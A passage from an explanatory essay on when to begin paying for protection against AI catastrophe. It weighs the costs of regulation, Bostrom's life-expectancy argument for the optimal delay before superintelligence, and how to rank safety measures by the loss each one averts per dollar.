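Early action can do harm as well as waste money. Sarma and colleagues point out that rules may favor large companies that can afford to comply, discourage the release of open models and restrict AI that defends computer systems. People tend to overlook these harms because nobody can count the research projects that the rules prevented.

These costs belong in c. In the tenfold example, protection should have started four months ago if c is 2% of L a year, but if these costs raise c to 5%, it should start seven months from now. A planner who can only guess at these costs can still check how much they would change the decision.

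When protection means delaying AI itself, the cost may include people's lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and aging. If it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would be better for the average person than never launching it, as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%:

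(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk, because the choice between launching now and never is artificial. Each day 170,000 people die, which adds up to about 0.8% of the world's population each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay saves about as many lives in expectation as it loses when it lowers the risk of killing everyone by 0.8 percentage points. In Bostrom's calculations the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is shortest when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

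Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. Someone who also counts future generations would put L far higher and accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk. No forecast of AI progress can settle this disagreement. The two sides may still agree on some decisions, because under many of the assumptions he considers, Bostrom favors moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

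Disagreements about L affect the starting date less when growth is faster. If two people's estimates of L differ tenfold, so that protection costs 2% of L by one estimate and 20% by the other, their starting dates are about three years apart at tenfold growth and more than six years apart at 3.6-fold growth.

If the distribution is a bell curve with a fixed median, planners can justify only a limited amount of spending on protection by widening it. In the tenfold example, where the median is four orders of magnitude away, widening the distribution raises today's hazard to at most about 7% a year, at a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude. Beyond that the hazard falls, because the probability is spread over so many levels that little of it is near today's. No bell curve with this median could therefore justify paying more than about 7% of L a year for protection now.

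That limit means little if L is enormous. Sarma and colleagues note that people can defend nearly any spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe. To prevent this, a planner has to ask how much of the loss each measure would actually avert. If a measure prevents a share e of it, the condition becomes

h × e × L > c

An additional safeguard may prevent very little loss, even when the potential loss is large. If the budget can't cover every measure that passes this test, the planner can rank them by loss prevented per dollar. For measures against the same catastrophe, the size of the loss, L, doesn't affect the ranking, so people who disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be can still agree on which measure to buy first.
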